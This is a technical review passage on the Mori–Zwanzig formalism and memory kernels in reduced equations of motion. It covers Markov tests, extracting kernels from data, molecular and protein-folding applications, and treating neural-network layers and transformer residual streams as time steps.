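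dp₁/dt = −q₁ − q₁/(1 + q₁²) − 2t q₁²p₁/(1 + q₁²)².

The last term is a friction that grows with time. Witteveen found that this equation agreed reasonably well with the average of 5,000 simulations that started from the same q₁ and p₁. He also reports a general result of Chorin and colleagues that, for ordinary mechanical systems, the t-model's memory term always removes energy from the reduced system.

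The method works badly when memory is short. In the two-variable example with r = 10, it gives x′ = (−1 + 2t)x, which makes x grow after t = 0.5. From x = 1 and y = 0, it predicts x = 7.4 at t = 2, but the true value is 0.20.

A kernel that never decays does not guarantee that the t-model is accurate either. In the circular motion x′ = ωy, y′ = −ωx, the kernel is constant, and the average of x from a start at 1 is cos ωt. The t-model gives e^(−ω²t²/2). The values are close at ωt = 0.5 (0.878 and 0.882), but at ωt = π the true average is −1 and the t-model gives 0.007. The integrand contains past values of x as well as the kernel, so the approximation fails once x has changed much.

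*On the estimation of the Mori-Zwanzig memory integral* derives error bounds for the t-model and for short-memory approximations, and gives sufficient conditions for them to converge. It also gives computable upper bounds on the memory integral, so a modeller can estimate the integral's importance before running a reduced model. *Renormalized Reduced Order Models with Memory for Long Time Prediction* (2017) treats the t-model as the first term of a series in powers of t. The next term requires a second expansion of the memory, because part of it is not yet a function of the resolved variables. The paper's test case is the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water.

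### Variables that absorb memory

An exponential kernel has an exact alternative to approximation. For a memory term G∫₀ᵗ e^(−a(t−s)) x(s) ds, define the new variable

m(t) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(−a(t−s)) x(s) ds.

Differentiating m gives m′ = x − am, with m(0) = 0, and the memory term becomes Gm(t), so x and m together obey equations without memory. In the two-variable example, where G = 2 and a = 10, m equals the hidden variable y when y starts at zero.

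Witteveen proves a version that includes noise. In units where k_BT = 1, a free particle of unit mass with friction kernel Ge^(−aτ) and matching noise obeys

v′ = √G z,

z′ = −√G v − az + √(2a) ξ(t),

where ξ is white noise of unit strength and z starts from a Gaussian distribution with unit variance. Eliminating z restores the original equation, including the fluctuation–dissipation relation. A kernel made of several exponentials needs one extra variable for each, and a decaying oscillation needs two. Simulators can therefore replace a stored history with a few additional numbers.

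Mori found a systematic way to add variables. He treated the noise F as a resolved variable and derived an equation for it, with its own memory and a new noise term, then did the same for the new noise. Stopping after n steps and treating the last noise as white gives a memoryless system with n extra variables. Witteveen warns that this is reasonable only if the coefficients do not grow quickly from one step to the next.

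One example is a gas atom that strikes the end of a long chain of masses and springs. Each step of Mori's method adds one more piece of the chain, and stopping corresponds to cutting the chain off. For an infinite chain, the kernel is proportional to J₁(s)/s, where J₁ is a Bessel function. It oscillates with an amplitude that falls as s^(−3/2), and no finite number of added variables reproduces it exactly. A few exponentials may still fit such a kernel well over a limited range of times.

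Long memory in a reduced equation can therefore be a sign that a variable is missing. The kernel alone does not identify that variable, since m, 2m and many unrelated physical quantities could produce the same memory in x. The missing piece may also be just a nonlinear function of a variable already in the equation, as in the earlier example x′ = −x³.

### Whether good variables are the Markovian ones

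In *What Is a Macrostate?* (2024), Shalizi and Moore turn this search for missing variables into a definition of macroscopic states. They ask whether the large-scale states of thermodynamics reflect the physics of a system or only the observer's ignorance. They answer that both contribute, because the observer chooses what to measure and the dynamics determine how finely the states must then be divided. The choice of measurement groups together all the full states that give the same reading. If past readings improve predictions, the groups are too coarse, and the observer must split them using further variables. Good macroscopic states are the coarsest groups that still distinguish the original readings and have the Markov property.

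Shalizi and Moore form these groups by treating two histories of readings as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for every future. The classes of equivalent histories are a Markov process by construction, and no other use of the same readings predicts better. For example, a magnet's response to an applied field depends on the fields applied before, but adding the present magnetisation to the description can replace that history.

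The Markov property alone would be a poor criterion. As Shalizi and Moore acknowledge, a description with a single state that covers every possibility is Markovian but predicts nothing. The full molecular description is also Markovian. In the two-variable example, x − 9.217y is Markovian too, and it decays faster than y alone. Shalizi and Moore's definition excludes the single-state case by requiring the groups to distinguish the chosen readings, and avoids needless detail by taking the coarsest groups that meet its requirements.

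They also compare descriptions by the share of each description's information that helps predict its future. For a cubic centimetre of argon measured every millisecond, the internal energy carries 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 are predictive, a share of 0.87. They estimate a share of 0.5 for the full molecular state at intervals of a nanosecond.

One objection is that an exact requirement can demand far too much detail. In the deterministic two-variable example, x and its rate of change together determine y, so an exact history of x determines the full state. The coarsest Markovian description that includes exact readings of x would then be the whole system. Shalizi and Moore consider readings of limited precision, which can prevent this extreme. But a Markovian description of a bead in water would still have to include the surrounding flow, although the bead's velocity alone gives a good approximate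 equation over long times. A practical definition would have to specify how much memory is tolerable and at what time scale.

Removing memory from a description can require an enormous number of variables, as it does for disordered magnets called spin glasses, which respond on time scales spanning sixteen orders of magnitude. Shalizi and Moore argue that a description of such a magnet can be Markovian if it records the probability of finding the magnet in each of its many temporary resting states. They concede that experimenters may not be able to measure the variables needed to complete a description. They also leave open why so few quantities, such as temperature, are enough to describe so many different materials.

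### Testing for memory

A researcher who has only a recorded signal can still test whether it is Markovian. To compare the usual tests, take the two-variable example with r = 3 and add white noise to both equations, so that the variables keep fluctuating. With suitable noise strengths, x and y reach a steady state in which they are uncorrelated, and the correlation function of x is

C(τ) = 0.789e^(−0.268τ) + 0.211e^(−3.732τ).

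The lag test fits a memoryless model to readings taken a time τ apart and repeats the fit for longer lags. For this signal, the fitted decay rate is −ln C(τ)/τ, which would be the same at every lag if x were Markovian.

The Chapman–Kolmogorov test checks whether the transition probabilities over one time step correctly predict those over two. If T(τ) is the matrix of probabilities for moving between states in a time τ, a Markov process must satisfy T(2τ) = T(τ)T(τ). For a single Gaussian variable, this condition reduces to C(2τ) = C(τ)².

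The residual test fits the next reading from the present one and checks whether earlier readings predict the error. The last column of the table gives roughly how many readings are needed for the correlation between this error and the previous reading, controlling for the present one, to reach twice its standard error.

| Lag τ | Fitted decay rate | C(τ)² | C(2τ) | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
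| 0.5 | 0.650 | 0.522 | 0.608 | 120 |
| 1 | 0.497 | 0.370 | 0.462 | 190 |
| 2 | 0.387 | 0.213 | 0.270 | 760 |
| 5 | 0.315 | 0.043 | 0.054 | 28,000 |
| 10 | 0.292 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 6.5 million |

The fitted rate approaches 0.268 slowly, and at lag 10 it is still 9% too high. A researcher may accept it too early because it appears to level off on a graph. The lag test also cannot detect a hidden variable that barely changes during the recording, because the signal then looks Markovian at every available lag.

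The Chapman–Kolmogorov test becomes easy to pass at long lags. The predicted correlation is still about 21% below the true one, but both are so small that sampling error hides the difference. Passing at lag 10 would therefore be weak evidence that x needs no memory.

The Chapman–Kolmogorov test can also miss memory entirely, even with unlimited data. Consider a record made of groups of three entries, where the first two are new fair coin tosses and the third is heads if they match and tails if they don't. Any two entries in the record are independent of each other, so every transition probability is one half and the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation holds at all lags. Yet the first two entries in each group determine the third. A residual test that checks for correlations with one earlier entry at a time also misses this memory, because detecting it requires using two earlier entries jointly.

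Measurement error causes the opposite mistake. Suppose that x is Markovian with decay rate 0.268, and the instrument adds an independent error to each reading, with 27% of x's variance. The correlation between readings is then 0.789e^(−0.268τ) at every lag above zero. From lag 2 onwards, this agrees with the C(τ) above to within about 0.0001, so all three tests would indicate the same memory even though no variable is missing. Readings at shorter lags can distinguish the two explanations, since at lag 0.1 the hidden variable gives a correlation of 0.91 and the measurement error gives 0.77.

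## Measuring memory from data

A failed Markov test shows that the past matters, but a researcher needs the memory kernel to find out how much and for how long. The kernel's definition involves the orthogonal dynamics, but a long record of the resolved variable is enough to compute it without solving those dynamics.

### The Volterra equation

Take one resolved variable A, measured from its mean, whose statistics do not change over time. With Mori's projection, and with the minus sign outside the kernel, its equation of motion is

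A′(t) = ΩA(t) − ∫₀ᵗ K(s)A(t − s) ds + F(t).

Multiplying by A(0) and averaging over many starting points in the record removes the noise and leaves an equation for the correlation function C(t):

C′(t) = ΩC(t) − ∫₀ᵗ K(s)C(t − s) ds.

A researcher can compute C(t), the average product of two readings a time t apart, from the record. Setting t = 0 gives Ω = C′(0)/C(0), which is zero for a single variable with steady statistics. Because the integral stops at lag t, the researcher can then find K, the only remaining unknown, one value at a time, starting at short lags. For several resolved variables, C, K and Ω become matrices, but the procedure is the same. According to the review *Introducing Memory in Coarse-Grained Molecular Simulations*, such methods also work for collective quantities, such as the density of a fluid.

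Suppose a record with readings 0.1 time units apart gives the correlations C(0) = 1, C(0.1) = 0.98 and C(0.2) = 0.93.

- **First step.** With Ω = 0, differentiating the equation and setting t = 0 gives K(0) = −C″(0)/C(0). Since C(−0.1) = C(0.1), the second derivative is about 2(0.98 − 1)/0.1² = −4, so K(0) ≈ 4.
- **Second step.** At lag 0.1 the slope of C is about (0.93 − 1)/0.2 = −0.35. Approximating the integral by the average of its two end values gives 0.35 = 0.05 [0.98 K(0) + K(0.1)], so K(0.1) ≈ 7 − 3.92 = 3.08.

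The next value, K(0.2), requires C(0.3), and so on.

Many molecular models replace ΩA with the force from the potential of mean force W. Multiplying the resulting equation by the initial velocity v(0) and averaging adds one more measurable correlation, between the force −W′(x(t)) and v(0).

### Why inversion amplifies errors

If C(0.1) were 0.981 instead of 0.98, K(0) would fall from 4 to 3.8 and K(0.1) would rise from 3.08 to 3.27. An error of 0.1% in one correlation thus changes the kernel by 5 or 6%. If the time between readings were halved, the same error in C would shift K(0) by 0.8 instead of 0.2.

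The error is amplified because K affects C only through an integral, which smooths out K's details. Recovering them amounts to differentiating C twice, and each derivative divides the error by the spacing. The example is a bad case, since sampling errors at neighbouring lags tend to move together and partly cancel in the differences, though rounding and instrument noise do not cancel this way.

At long lags, C(t) shrinks towards zero while its sampling error stays about the same size, so the error obscures the tail of the kernel. The tail may still supply most of the friction, which is the integral of the kernel. A component a thousandth as high as the kernel's initial peak that lasts ten thousand times longer contributes ten times as much to that integral.

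One remedy is to solve for the running integral G(t) = ∫₀ᵗ K(s) ds. Integrating the Volterra equation by parts, again with Ω = 0, gives

G(t)C(0) = −C′(t) − ∫₀ᵗ G(s)C′(t − s) ds,

which needs only one derivative of C. In the example, G(0.1) ≈ 0.35. An error of 0.001 in C(0.2) changes G(0.1) by 1.4% but K(0.1) by about 3%. *Conformational isomerization dynamics in solvent violates both the Stokes-Einstein relation* (2023) extracts this running integral directly from simulated trajectories of butane.

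A researcher who knows the equations of motion can compute memory kernels from them without sampling. Zhu and Venturi do this, partly because data-based methods often need many trajectories. They add that first-principles calculations are often complicated and do not generalise well to systems without a gap between time scales.

### Running the orthogonal dynamics on a recorded trajectory

The Volterra equation gives the total kernel but not how much each force contributes to it. Carof, Vuilleumier and Rotenberg's *Two algorithms to compute projected correlation functions in molecular dynamics simulations* (2014) removed this limit by computing the orthogonal dynamics itself. A recorded trajectory already contains the true motion, and with one resolved variable, the orthogonal dynamics differs from that motion only by multiples of the resolved variable, as the earlier existence argument showed.

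Let p(m) be the momentum of one particle at step m of a simulation and f(m) the force on it. The first algorithm starts with w₀(m) = f(m) and repeatedly applies

wₙ₊₁(m) = wₙ(m + 1) + βₙ p(m + 1) δt, where βₙ = Σ f(m)wₙ(m) / Σ p(m)².

The first term takes the value of w one step later in the record, which advances w by the true dynamics. The second term removes the part of the change that the momentum could explain. Its coefficient follows from the antisymmetry of L, which makes the average of (Lw)p equal to minus the average of wf. After n rounds, wₙ(m) is the noise at time nδt for a copy of the system that started at step m. The kernel at that lag is the average of f(m)wₙ(m) divided by the average of p². The computing time is proportional to the length of the record times the number of lags.

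The first algorithm needs the whole trajectory in advance. The second keeps a fixed number of starting points and works while the simulation runs. It leaves the later forces as they are and corrects the starting value instead:

w̃ₙ₊₁(m) = w̃ₙ(m) + αₙ f(m + n) δt, where αₙ = Σ w̃ₙ(m)p(m + n) / Σ p(m + n)².

Averaging w̃ₙ(m)f(m + n) then gives the same correlation.

Carof and colleagues tested both algorithms on 1,000 identical particles that repel strongly at short range and attract weakly further apart. The resolved variable was the momentum of one particle. Both agreed with a standard inversion based on Laplace transforms. The integral of the kernel gave a friction of about 5.2 in the simulation's units, while the integral of the ordinary force correlation was zero.

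That friction implies a diffusion coefficient of 0.29, while the velocity correlations gave 0.33. The two would be equal if the kernel were complete, so the gap of about 12% indicates the numerical error that remains even in a simple liquid.

The recovered noise had many more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution would. The algorithms also split the force into its repulsive and attractive parts, and nearly all the friction came from the repulsion. An older way to get such a breakdown is to hold the particle still, as if its mass were infinite, and record the force on it. The kernel is then an ordinary correlation function, but holding the particle still changes the system's motion.

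### The equation for snapshots

Most data consist of snapshots, and a derivative estimated from widely spaced readings is unreliable. The regression construction described earlier avoids derivatives. For linear fits and steady statistics, its functions become fixed coefficients:

xₙ₊₁ = M₀xₙ + M₁xₙ₋₁ + … + Mₙx₀ + Wₙ,

where Wₙ is the noise. (A system whose rule changes from step to step would need new coefficients at every step.) Multiplying by x₀ and averaging removes the noise, and with Cₖ for the correlation at a lag of k steps,

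Cₖ₊₁ = M₀Cₖ + M₁Cₖ₋₁ + … + MₖC₀.

For the made-up series, M₀ = C₁/C₀ = 0.98 and M₁ = (C₂ − M₀C₁)/C₀ = 0.93 − 0.9604 = −0.0304. With a spacing of δ = 0.1, −M₁/δ² is 3.04, close to the 3.08 found for K(0.1).

The coefficient M₀ = 0.98 already includes the memory that acts during the step, so it is not purely Markovian in the earlier sense. The continuous-time Markovian term is zero here, so on its own it would leave x unchanged and give a coefficient of 1.

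Lin, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven learning for the Mori–Zwanzig formalism*, apply this recursion to several observables at once. Using only M₀ gives extended dynamic mode decomposition, a method that predicts the next values of a set of observables as linear combinations of their present values. The matrices M₁, M₂ and so on add memory to that model with little extra computation, because the recursion inverts only the matrix C₀.

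### The Lorenz '96 test

Lin and colleagues tested the method on the Lorenz '96 system, a simple chaotic model often used in weather research. Twenty variables sit on a ring, and each changes at the rate

dφᵢ/dt = (φᵢ₊₁ − φᵢ₋₂)φᵢ₋₁ − φᵢ + 8.

The observer sees only variables 1, 4, 8 and 14, plus a constant to account for their means. Small errors in this system grow by a factor of e in about 0.62 time units, the Lyapunov time. The correlation estimates come from a run of 100,000 time units with a snapshot every 0.01.

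For a step of 0.3, M₀ carried over about 30% of each observed variable into its next value. The Markovian matrix of the continuous-time equation, extrapolated over the same step, would have carried over 95 to 100%. Nearly all of the difference comes from memory within the step.

The prediction test used 20,000 segments from a separate run, each with 500 snapshots of history. Lin and colleagues set the future noise to zero because it cannot be known. Including memory reduced the average error in every case. The gain levelled off after a short history, and a memory length of 0.24, about 40% of the Lyapunov time, was enough for their comparison across prediction horizons. They plot the improvement but give no percentage. For predictions 0.2 ahead, the plotted mean squared errors for all settings lie between roughly 27 and 40, so memory removed at most about a third of the error. They say the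 error remained large and attribute this to the choice of observables.

Memory helps here because past readings carry information about the present values of the sixteen hidden variables. But the coefficients do not make the best use of that information, because the recursion makes Wₙ uncorrelated only with x₀, not with all the later readings that enter the prediction. A direct regression on the last h snapshots makes its error uncorrelated with all of them, but it requires inverting a matrix h times as wide. Lin and colleagues report, without showing the data, that the regression has smaller prediction errors. They leave open which method is better for the same computing effort.

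They also recovered the noise and found that its correlations matched the kernel, as the fluctuation–dissipation relation requires. This is a strict check on the computation but gives little information about the Lorenz system, because the relation holds for any system with steady statistics.

### Butane in water

Butane's dihedral angle has a few preferred values, and the molecule has to cross an energy barrier to move between them. The friction on this angle could come from the surrounding water or from the molecule's other internal motions. Daldrop and colleagues reported in 2018 that most of it comes from the internal motions (*Butane dihedral angle dynamics in water is dominated by internal friction*).

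*Analysis and Simulation of Generalized Langevin Equations with Non-Gaussian Orthogonal Forces* compares a free butane molecule with one whose two inner carbon atoms are fixed in space. The angle-dependent part of the memory was much smaller in the fixed molecule, so the motion of those atoms must produce much of it in the free molecule.

Another way to separate the two sources is to change the solvent. *The role of memory-dependent friction and solvent viscosity in isomerization kinetics* describes simulations of one butane molecule in mixtures of water and glycerol, and in "super-heavy" water with artificially increased molecular masses. Viscosity rises as the square root of the mass, so water a hundred times heavier is ten times as viscous. The simulations violated two standard rules: the Stokes–Einstein relation, in which friction is proportional to viscosity, and Kramers' theory, which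 predicts the rate of barrier crossing from memoryless friction.

Results from super-heavy water can mislead and need careful interpretation. Making the solvent molecules a hundred times heavier does not change how their positions are distributed at equilibrium, but it makes them move ten times more slowly. For a butane molecule held still, the solvent's memory kernel therefore keeps its height and lasts ten times as long. The total friction rises tenfold, but all the extra friction comes from longer lags, so it has little effect on a molecule that crosses the barrier quickly. The kernel may change differently in a solvent that is viscous for other reasons.

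### Protein folding

In *Fast protein folding is governed by memory-dependent friction*, Dalton, Ayaz and colleagues (2022) extracted kernels for eight small proteins from published simulations, using the fraction of native contacts as the single resolved variable. For the protein α₃D, *Subdiffusion from competition between multi-exponential friction memory and energy barriers* puts the unfolded state at a fraction of 0.52, the folded state at 0.75 and the top of the barrier between them at 0.67.

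The proteins folded faster than predicted for memoryless friction, in some cases by a factor of 10. Friction also affected folding speed more than barrier height did, especially for larger proteins. *Memory and Friction* (2024), a review that covers the same work, reports that total friction rises with chain length, while barrier height shows no such trend.

The motion near the top of the barrier explains why memory speeds up folding. For a particle of unit mass on a barrier of unit curvature,

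x″(t) = x(t) − ∫₀ᵗ K(s)x′(t − s) ds.

Substituting x = e^(λt) and letting the lower-order transients die out gives λ² + λK̂(λ) = 1, where K̂(λ) = ∫₀^∞ K(s)e^(−λs) ds. If the total friction is 10 and acts instantly, then K̂ = 10 and λ = 0.099. If the kernel is e^(−s/10), which has the same integral, then λ = 0.433. The particle leaves the barrier more than four times as fast because it is gone before most of the friction can act. In Grote and Hynes's theory of barrier crossing, the crossing rate increases by the same factor.

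Sampling error is too small to explain the discrepancy of up to a factor of 10. *Memory and Friction* describes one simulation of 707 µs in which the protein folded and unfolded 12 times. If the waiting times are exponentially distributed, the average of 12 of them has a standard error of about 29%. A model whose kernel is a sum of several exponentials predicted the folding and unfolding times most accurately.

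The 2025 preprint of *Hierarchical friction memory leads to subdiffusive configurational dynamics of fast-folding proteins* (Klimek, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) describes both the decay times and the friction coefficients of those exponentials as exponentially spaced, so each is a roughly constant multiple of the one before. A sum of exponentials spaced this way resembles a power law between its shortest and longest decay times. It reproduces the proteins' subdiffusion, in which the mean squared displacement of the coordinate grows more slowly than linearly with time. Klimek and colleagues conclude that memory contributes more to this subdiffusion than the free-energy landscape does.

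Simulations of the reduced equation also reproduce the mean squared displacements of α₃D and of a second protein, λ-repressor. This is weaker evidence than the folding times, because the displacement depends closely on the same correlations used to compute the kernel, whereas a folding time depends on rare crossings of a barrier.

All these results come from molecular simulations, so any errors in the simulated forces would affect them. Experimental tests are easier for larger objects. Carof and colleagues mention particle-tracking experiments that measured the random force on particles suspended in a liquid and compared it with hydrodynamic theory.

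### Markov state models with memory

A Markov state model divides a molecule's possible shapes into states and estimates the probability of moving between them within a fixed lag time. As *Thermodynamics and Kinetics of Drug-Target Binding by Molecular Simulation* explains, the lag time must be long enough for the transitions to be memoryless but short enough to show the steps of interest. A long lag time requires long simulations.

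Cao, Huang and colleagues proposed a version with memory in 2020, the quasi-Markov state model. If T(t) is the matrix of transition probabilities over a time t, the model uses

T′(t) = T(t)T′(0) + ∫₀^min(t, τ_K) T(t − s)K(s) ds,

where τ_K is the time after which the kernel is negligible. The simulations then need to cover only the time τ_K, and the equation supplies the transition probabilities at longer times.

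The two-variable example with r = 3, where the true slow decay rate is 0.268, shows how much this can save. The table compares the memoryless fit at various lags with the snapshot equation for a step of 0.5, using the exact correlations up to the same lag.

| Longest lag used | Memoryless fit | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.497 | 0.380 |
| 1.5 | 0.425 | 0.304 |
| 2 | 0.387 | 0.280 |
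| 10 | 0.292 | – |

A model with memory that uses correlations up to lag 2 gives a more accurate rate than a memoryless model fitted at lag 10. Correlations estimated from real data contain sampling errors, which reduce this advantage.

*Critical role of backbone coordination in the mRNA recognition* applies the method to a protein complex that uses a short strand of RNA to find matching messenger RNA. It groups 81 small states into 4 large ones and checks the result with the Chapman–Kolmogorov test. At each lag, a kernel for 4 states has 16 entries instead of the 6,561 needed for 81 states.

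The kernel is hard to estimate from noisy, sparse data, even with few states, according to *Markov-Type State Models to Describe Non-Markovian Dynamics*. A simpler alternative is coring, which counts a transition only if the molecule reaches the core of the new state or stays there for a minimum time. This removes many brief recrossings of the boundary, which are one source of apparent memory. Specialists have not settled on an approach. In Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *LiveCoMS Roundtable*, more than ten developers of memoryless models discuss the limitations of that framework and proposals to extend or abandon it.

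### Whether the kernel belongs to the molecule

Even exact correlations determine the memory kernel only for a given form of the equation of motion, and different forms can give different kernels for the same trajectory. *Generalized Langevin Equation with a Non-Linear Potential of Mean Force* demonstrates this for butane's dihedral angle. A Volterra inversion that assumes linear friction gives a kernel clearly different from the linear kernel in the paper's own equation, which also contains a nonlinear memory term. The paper attributes the difference to nonlinear memory, which the simpler equation can represent only through its linear kernel.

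A short record can also make slow memory look like a slope in the free energy. If part of the kernel, k, barely decays during the recording, it contributes the force −k[x(t) − x(0)], as a spring attached to the starting position would. A modeller can separate the two effects by taking the potential of mean force from the distribution of x, but only if the record is long enough for x to visit all its usual values many times.

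The best way to check the fitted equation is to test it on quantities not used in the fit. The protein models with memory predict folding times well, while Markovian models with the same free energy do not. This is good evidence for long-lived friction along the chosen coordinate, even if the details of the kernel remain uncertain.

Another objection is that a large kernel for a protein may reflect a poor choice of coordinate, and that a different one might have little or no memory, like x + 0.217y in the two-variable example. *Memory and Friction* partly answers this by reporting strong memory for the fraction of native contacts. Earlier work on the same simulations had argued that this was the best coordinate for identifying the transition between the folded and unfolded states, which researchers often take as a sign that a coordinate has little memory. The strong memory is therefore not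 due to an obviously bad coordinate, but some other coordinate might still need less.

Adding coordinates does not necessarily simplify the description. *The influence of multi-dimensionality and off-diagonal non-Markovian friction coupling on coarse-grained dynamics* (2025) studies pentane, a chain of five carbon atoms with two dihedral angles. It computes one kernel for an average coordinate and a matrix of kernels for the two separate angles. The off-diagonal entries describe how the past motion of one angle affects the other. Fixing the three inner carbon atoms reduces the internal friction, and the paper suggests that this friction is related to the coupling between the angles. A single kernel for the average coordinate cannot show this coupling, so it does not reliably identify which parts of the molecule cause the friction.

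## Treating the layers of a neural network as time steps

A neural network computes each layer's activation vector from the previous layer's, much as a mechanical system moves from one state to the next, so the layer number can be treated as time. *The Mori-Zwanzig formulation of deep learning* (Venturi and Li, 2022) applies the Mori–Zwanzig formalism to this sequence and appears to give the first full derivation for a network's layers. *An Efficient Deep Learning Technique for the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2017) had already discussed the formalism alongside a neural network, but the time in its equations is the physical time of a fluid flow.

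A mechanical system usually follows the same rule at every moment, while each layer of a network has its own weights. The layers may also differ in size and in the range of their activations. Venturi and Li therefore give each layer its own map and projection. The discrete-time equation needs one coefficient for each lag when the system's rule is fixed, but one for each pair of layers in a network.

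### The recursion from the output backwards

Let X₀ be the network's input and Xₙ the activation vector after n layers, with L layers in all. Venturi and Li mainly study networks of the form

Xₙ₊₁ = Fₙ(Xₙ) + ξₙ,

where Fₙ is the layer's map and ξₙ is random noise, independent from layer to layer. Setting ξₙ to zero gives an ordinary network. In both cases the full activation vector has the Markov property.

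The equation follows the output rather than the activations. Let u(X_L) be the output, and define

qₙ(x) = E[u(X_L) | X_L₋ₙ = x],

the expected output when the activation vector n layers before the end is x. Then q₀ is u itself, and q_L is the function that the whole network computes from its input. An operator Gₙ turns qₙ into qₙ₊₁. In a network without random noise, it simply inserts one more layer: qₙ₊₁(x) = qₙ(F(x)), where F is the layer between the two vectors. The recursion thus starts at the output and works back to the input. In a system with an unchanging rule this order would make no difference, because every step applies the same map.

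At each layer, the projection Pₙ approximates qₙ with a chosen set of functions of the activation vector, such as constants and linear functions. The remainder satisfies

Qₙqₙ = QₙGₙ₋₁(Pₙ₋₁qₙ₋₁ + Qₙ₋₁qₙ₋₁).

Substituting this equation into itself until it reaches the output gives

qₙ₊₁ = GₙPₙqₙ + Gₙ Σₘ Φ(n, m)Pₘqₘ + GₙΦ(n, 0)Q₀q₀,

where m runs from 0 to n − 1 and

Φ(n, m) = (QₙGₙ₋₁) ⋯ (Qₘ₊₁Gₘ).

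The first term is the Markovian term, which Venturi and Li call the streaming term. The sum is the memory term, and the last term is the noise term. Φ acts as the orthogonal dynamics. At each layer, it propagates a function and then removes the part that the projection can represent. The noise term is unrelated to the random vectors ξₙ and can be present in a network without them.

### Memory of earlier layers

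In this equation, memory refers to functions nearer the output. Venturi and Li also give an equivalent form, based on a discrete Dyson identity, that contains the activations of earlier layers. A small made-up network shows how it works. Each layer has two activations, a and b, and the projection keeps a and replaces b with zero. The relevant parts of the last three layers are

a₃ = a₂ + 2b₂, b₂ = a₁ − ½b₁, b₁ = 3a₀ + b₀.

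The projection accounts for a₂ but misses 2b₂. One layer earlier, this remainder equals 2a₁ − b₁, so 2a₁ becomes a memory term and −b₁ is left over. Repeating the step gives

a₃ = a₂ + 2a₁ − 3a₀ − b₀.

The last term is noise. The coefficients 2 and −3 apply only to this output layer, and another layer would have its own.

"Noise" means different things in the two forms. In the recursion for qₙ, the noise term starts from Q₀q₀, so it vanishes whenever the projection can represent the output function exactly. Here the projection keeps the output, a₃, so the recursion has no noise term and even the effect of b₀ is part of the memory. In the second form, "noise" and "memory" have their usual meanings.

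### When memory fades with depth

Venturi and Li give a condition under which memory and noise shrink with the number of layers. They measure a function's size as the square root of the integral of its square over the possible activation vectors. If every step QₙGₙ₋₁ reduces the size of every function by at least a fixed factor, then Φ shrinks exponentially as the number of steps grows. For example, if each step at least halves the size of every function, less than a thousandth remains after ten layers. A modeller could then keep only the terms from a few layers.

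Random noise can ensure this condition whatever the weights are. With noise, Gₙ averages a function over nearby activation vectors, which smooths out the function's variations. Venturi and Li prove the result for layers whose maps produce values between −1 and 1. With 100 neurons per layer, adding uniform noise between about −0.55 and 0.55 after the first layer is enough to shrink every function by a factor of 100 there.

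However, the noise must grow with depth. As the number of neurons increases, the required noise range approaches ±0.5 after the first layer, ±1.5 after the second and ±2.5 after the third. From the second layer on, it is wider than the range of the signal. These conditions are sufficient, so a particular network might need less noise. But under a slightly stronger version of the condition, Venturi and Li show that the network's output also shrinks exponentially with depth, unless the output weights grow exponentially to compensate. Noise strong enough to guarantee fading memory for any weights therefore also removes most of the signal.

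Without random noise, the condition is too strict. For example, a single neuron with the map tanh(0.1x) squeezes the interval from −1 to 1 to about a tenth of its width. Suppose v is a wave that oscillates many times inside the narrow interval and is zero outside it. Then v(tanh(0.1x)) is the same wave stretched over the whole interval. The integral of its square is about ten times larger, and subtracting its projection onto straight lines removes almost none of it. Venturi and Li suggest that limits on the weights could in principle satisfy the condition for networks without noise, but this example shows that small weights cannot do so for every function. A network may still have little memory if the particular functions it produces shrink.

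### The two-layer example

Venturi and Li demonstrate this with a network that has one input, two layers of 20 neurons and a linear output. They trained it to reproduce a rapidly oscillating function of the input:

q₂(x) = α · tanh(W₁ tanh(W₀x + b₀) + b₁).

The projection keeps constant and linear functions of the 20 activations. The output q₀(x) = α · x is already linear, so Q₀q₀ = 0 and the noise term vanishes. One layer earlier, the function is

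q₁(x) = α · tanh(W₁x + b₁),

and the projection replaces it with β₀ + β · x. The constant β₀ is the average of q₁ over all activation vectors with entries between −1 and 1. Each βⱼ is three times the average of q₁xⱼ, because xⱼ² averages one third. The network's output is then

q₂(x) = β₀ + β · tanh(W₀x + b₀) + memory,

where the memory term is q₁ − Pq₁, evaluated at the first layer's activations.

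During training, Venturi and Li limited the entries of W₁ to at most 0.1. This keeps the second layer nearly linear because tanh(z) is close to z when z is small. If every entry in a row were ±0.1 and the bias were zero, the sum entering tanh would typically be about 0.26, and tanh(0.26) is about 0.254. In the trained network, the size of q₁ − Pq₁ was 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ times the size of q₀.

With so little memory, the second layer is nearly redundant. For N neurons and d inputs, dropping the memory term reduces the number of parameters from N(N + d + 3) to N(d + 2) + 1, or from 480 to 61 with 20 neurons and one input.

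Venturi and Li's projection weights every point in the 20-dimensional cube of activations equally, but varying a single input only moves the activations along a curve through that cube. The small ratio therefore does not directly give the error on real inputs, which may be larger or smaller than the average over the cube. A projection weighted by the activations that real inputs produce would be closer to the conditional expectation used for molecules.

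They also state that unconstrained training does not guarantee a small memory term. Adding higher-degree polynomials to the projection would reduce the remainder quickly, but could require very many of them. For 20 activations, there are 1,771 terms up to degree three, far more than the network's 480 parameters.

With a linear projection, a network without memory is equivalent to one with a single hidden layer, so memory measures what the later layers add to the first. Such a network can approximate a wide range of functions if it has enough neurons, but a trained network that uses its depth for nonlinear computation should have substantial memory under this projection. Venturi and Li leave open how to approximate the memory and noise terms effectively.

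### How the formalism fits transformers

Language models are usually transformers, which differ from these networks in ways that affect memory. A transformer keeps an activation vector, called the residual stream, at every position in the text. Each layer adds to this vector instead of replacing it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as

h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ₋₁),

so the final vector is the initial one plus the contributions of all the layers.

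Mori–Zwanzig memory comes from what a reduced description omits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) uses the word in a different sense when it describes the residual stream as a "shared memory". A later layer can use old information because it is still present in the stream.

Residual connections can make that memory last, because they preserve omitted content along with everything else. Suppose a is resolved and b is hidden, and each layer applies

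aₙ₊₁ = aₙ + εbₙ, bₙ₊₁ = bₙ + caₙ.

Eliminating b gives

aₙ₊₁ = aₙ + εc(aₙ₋₁ + … + a₀) + εb₀.

Every earlier layer has the same weight, and the effect of the hidden starting value never fades. If each layer instead kept only a tenth of b, the weights would fall tenfold with each layer further back. A transformer layer can erase old content by adding its negative, so memory may still fade, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it. Venturi and Li's result on random noise does not cover this case, because adding to the stream doesn't keep its values within a fixed range.

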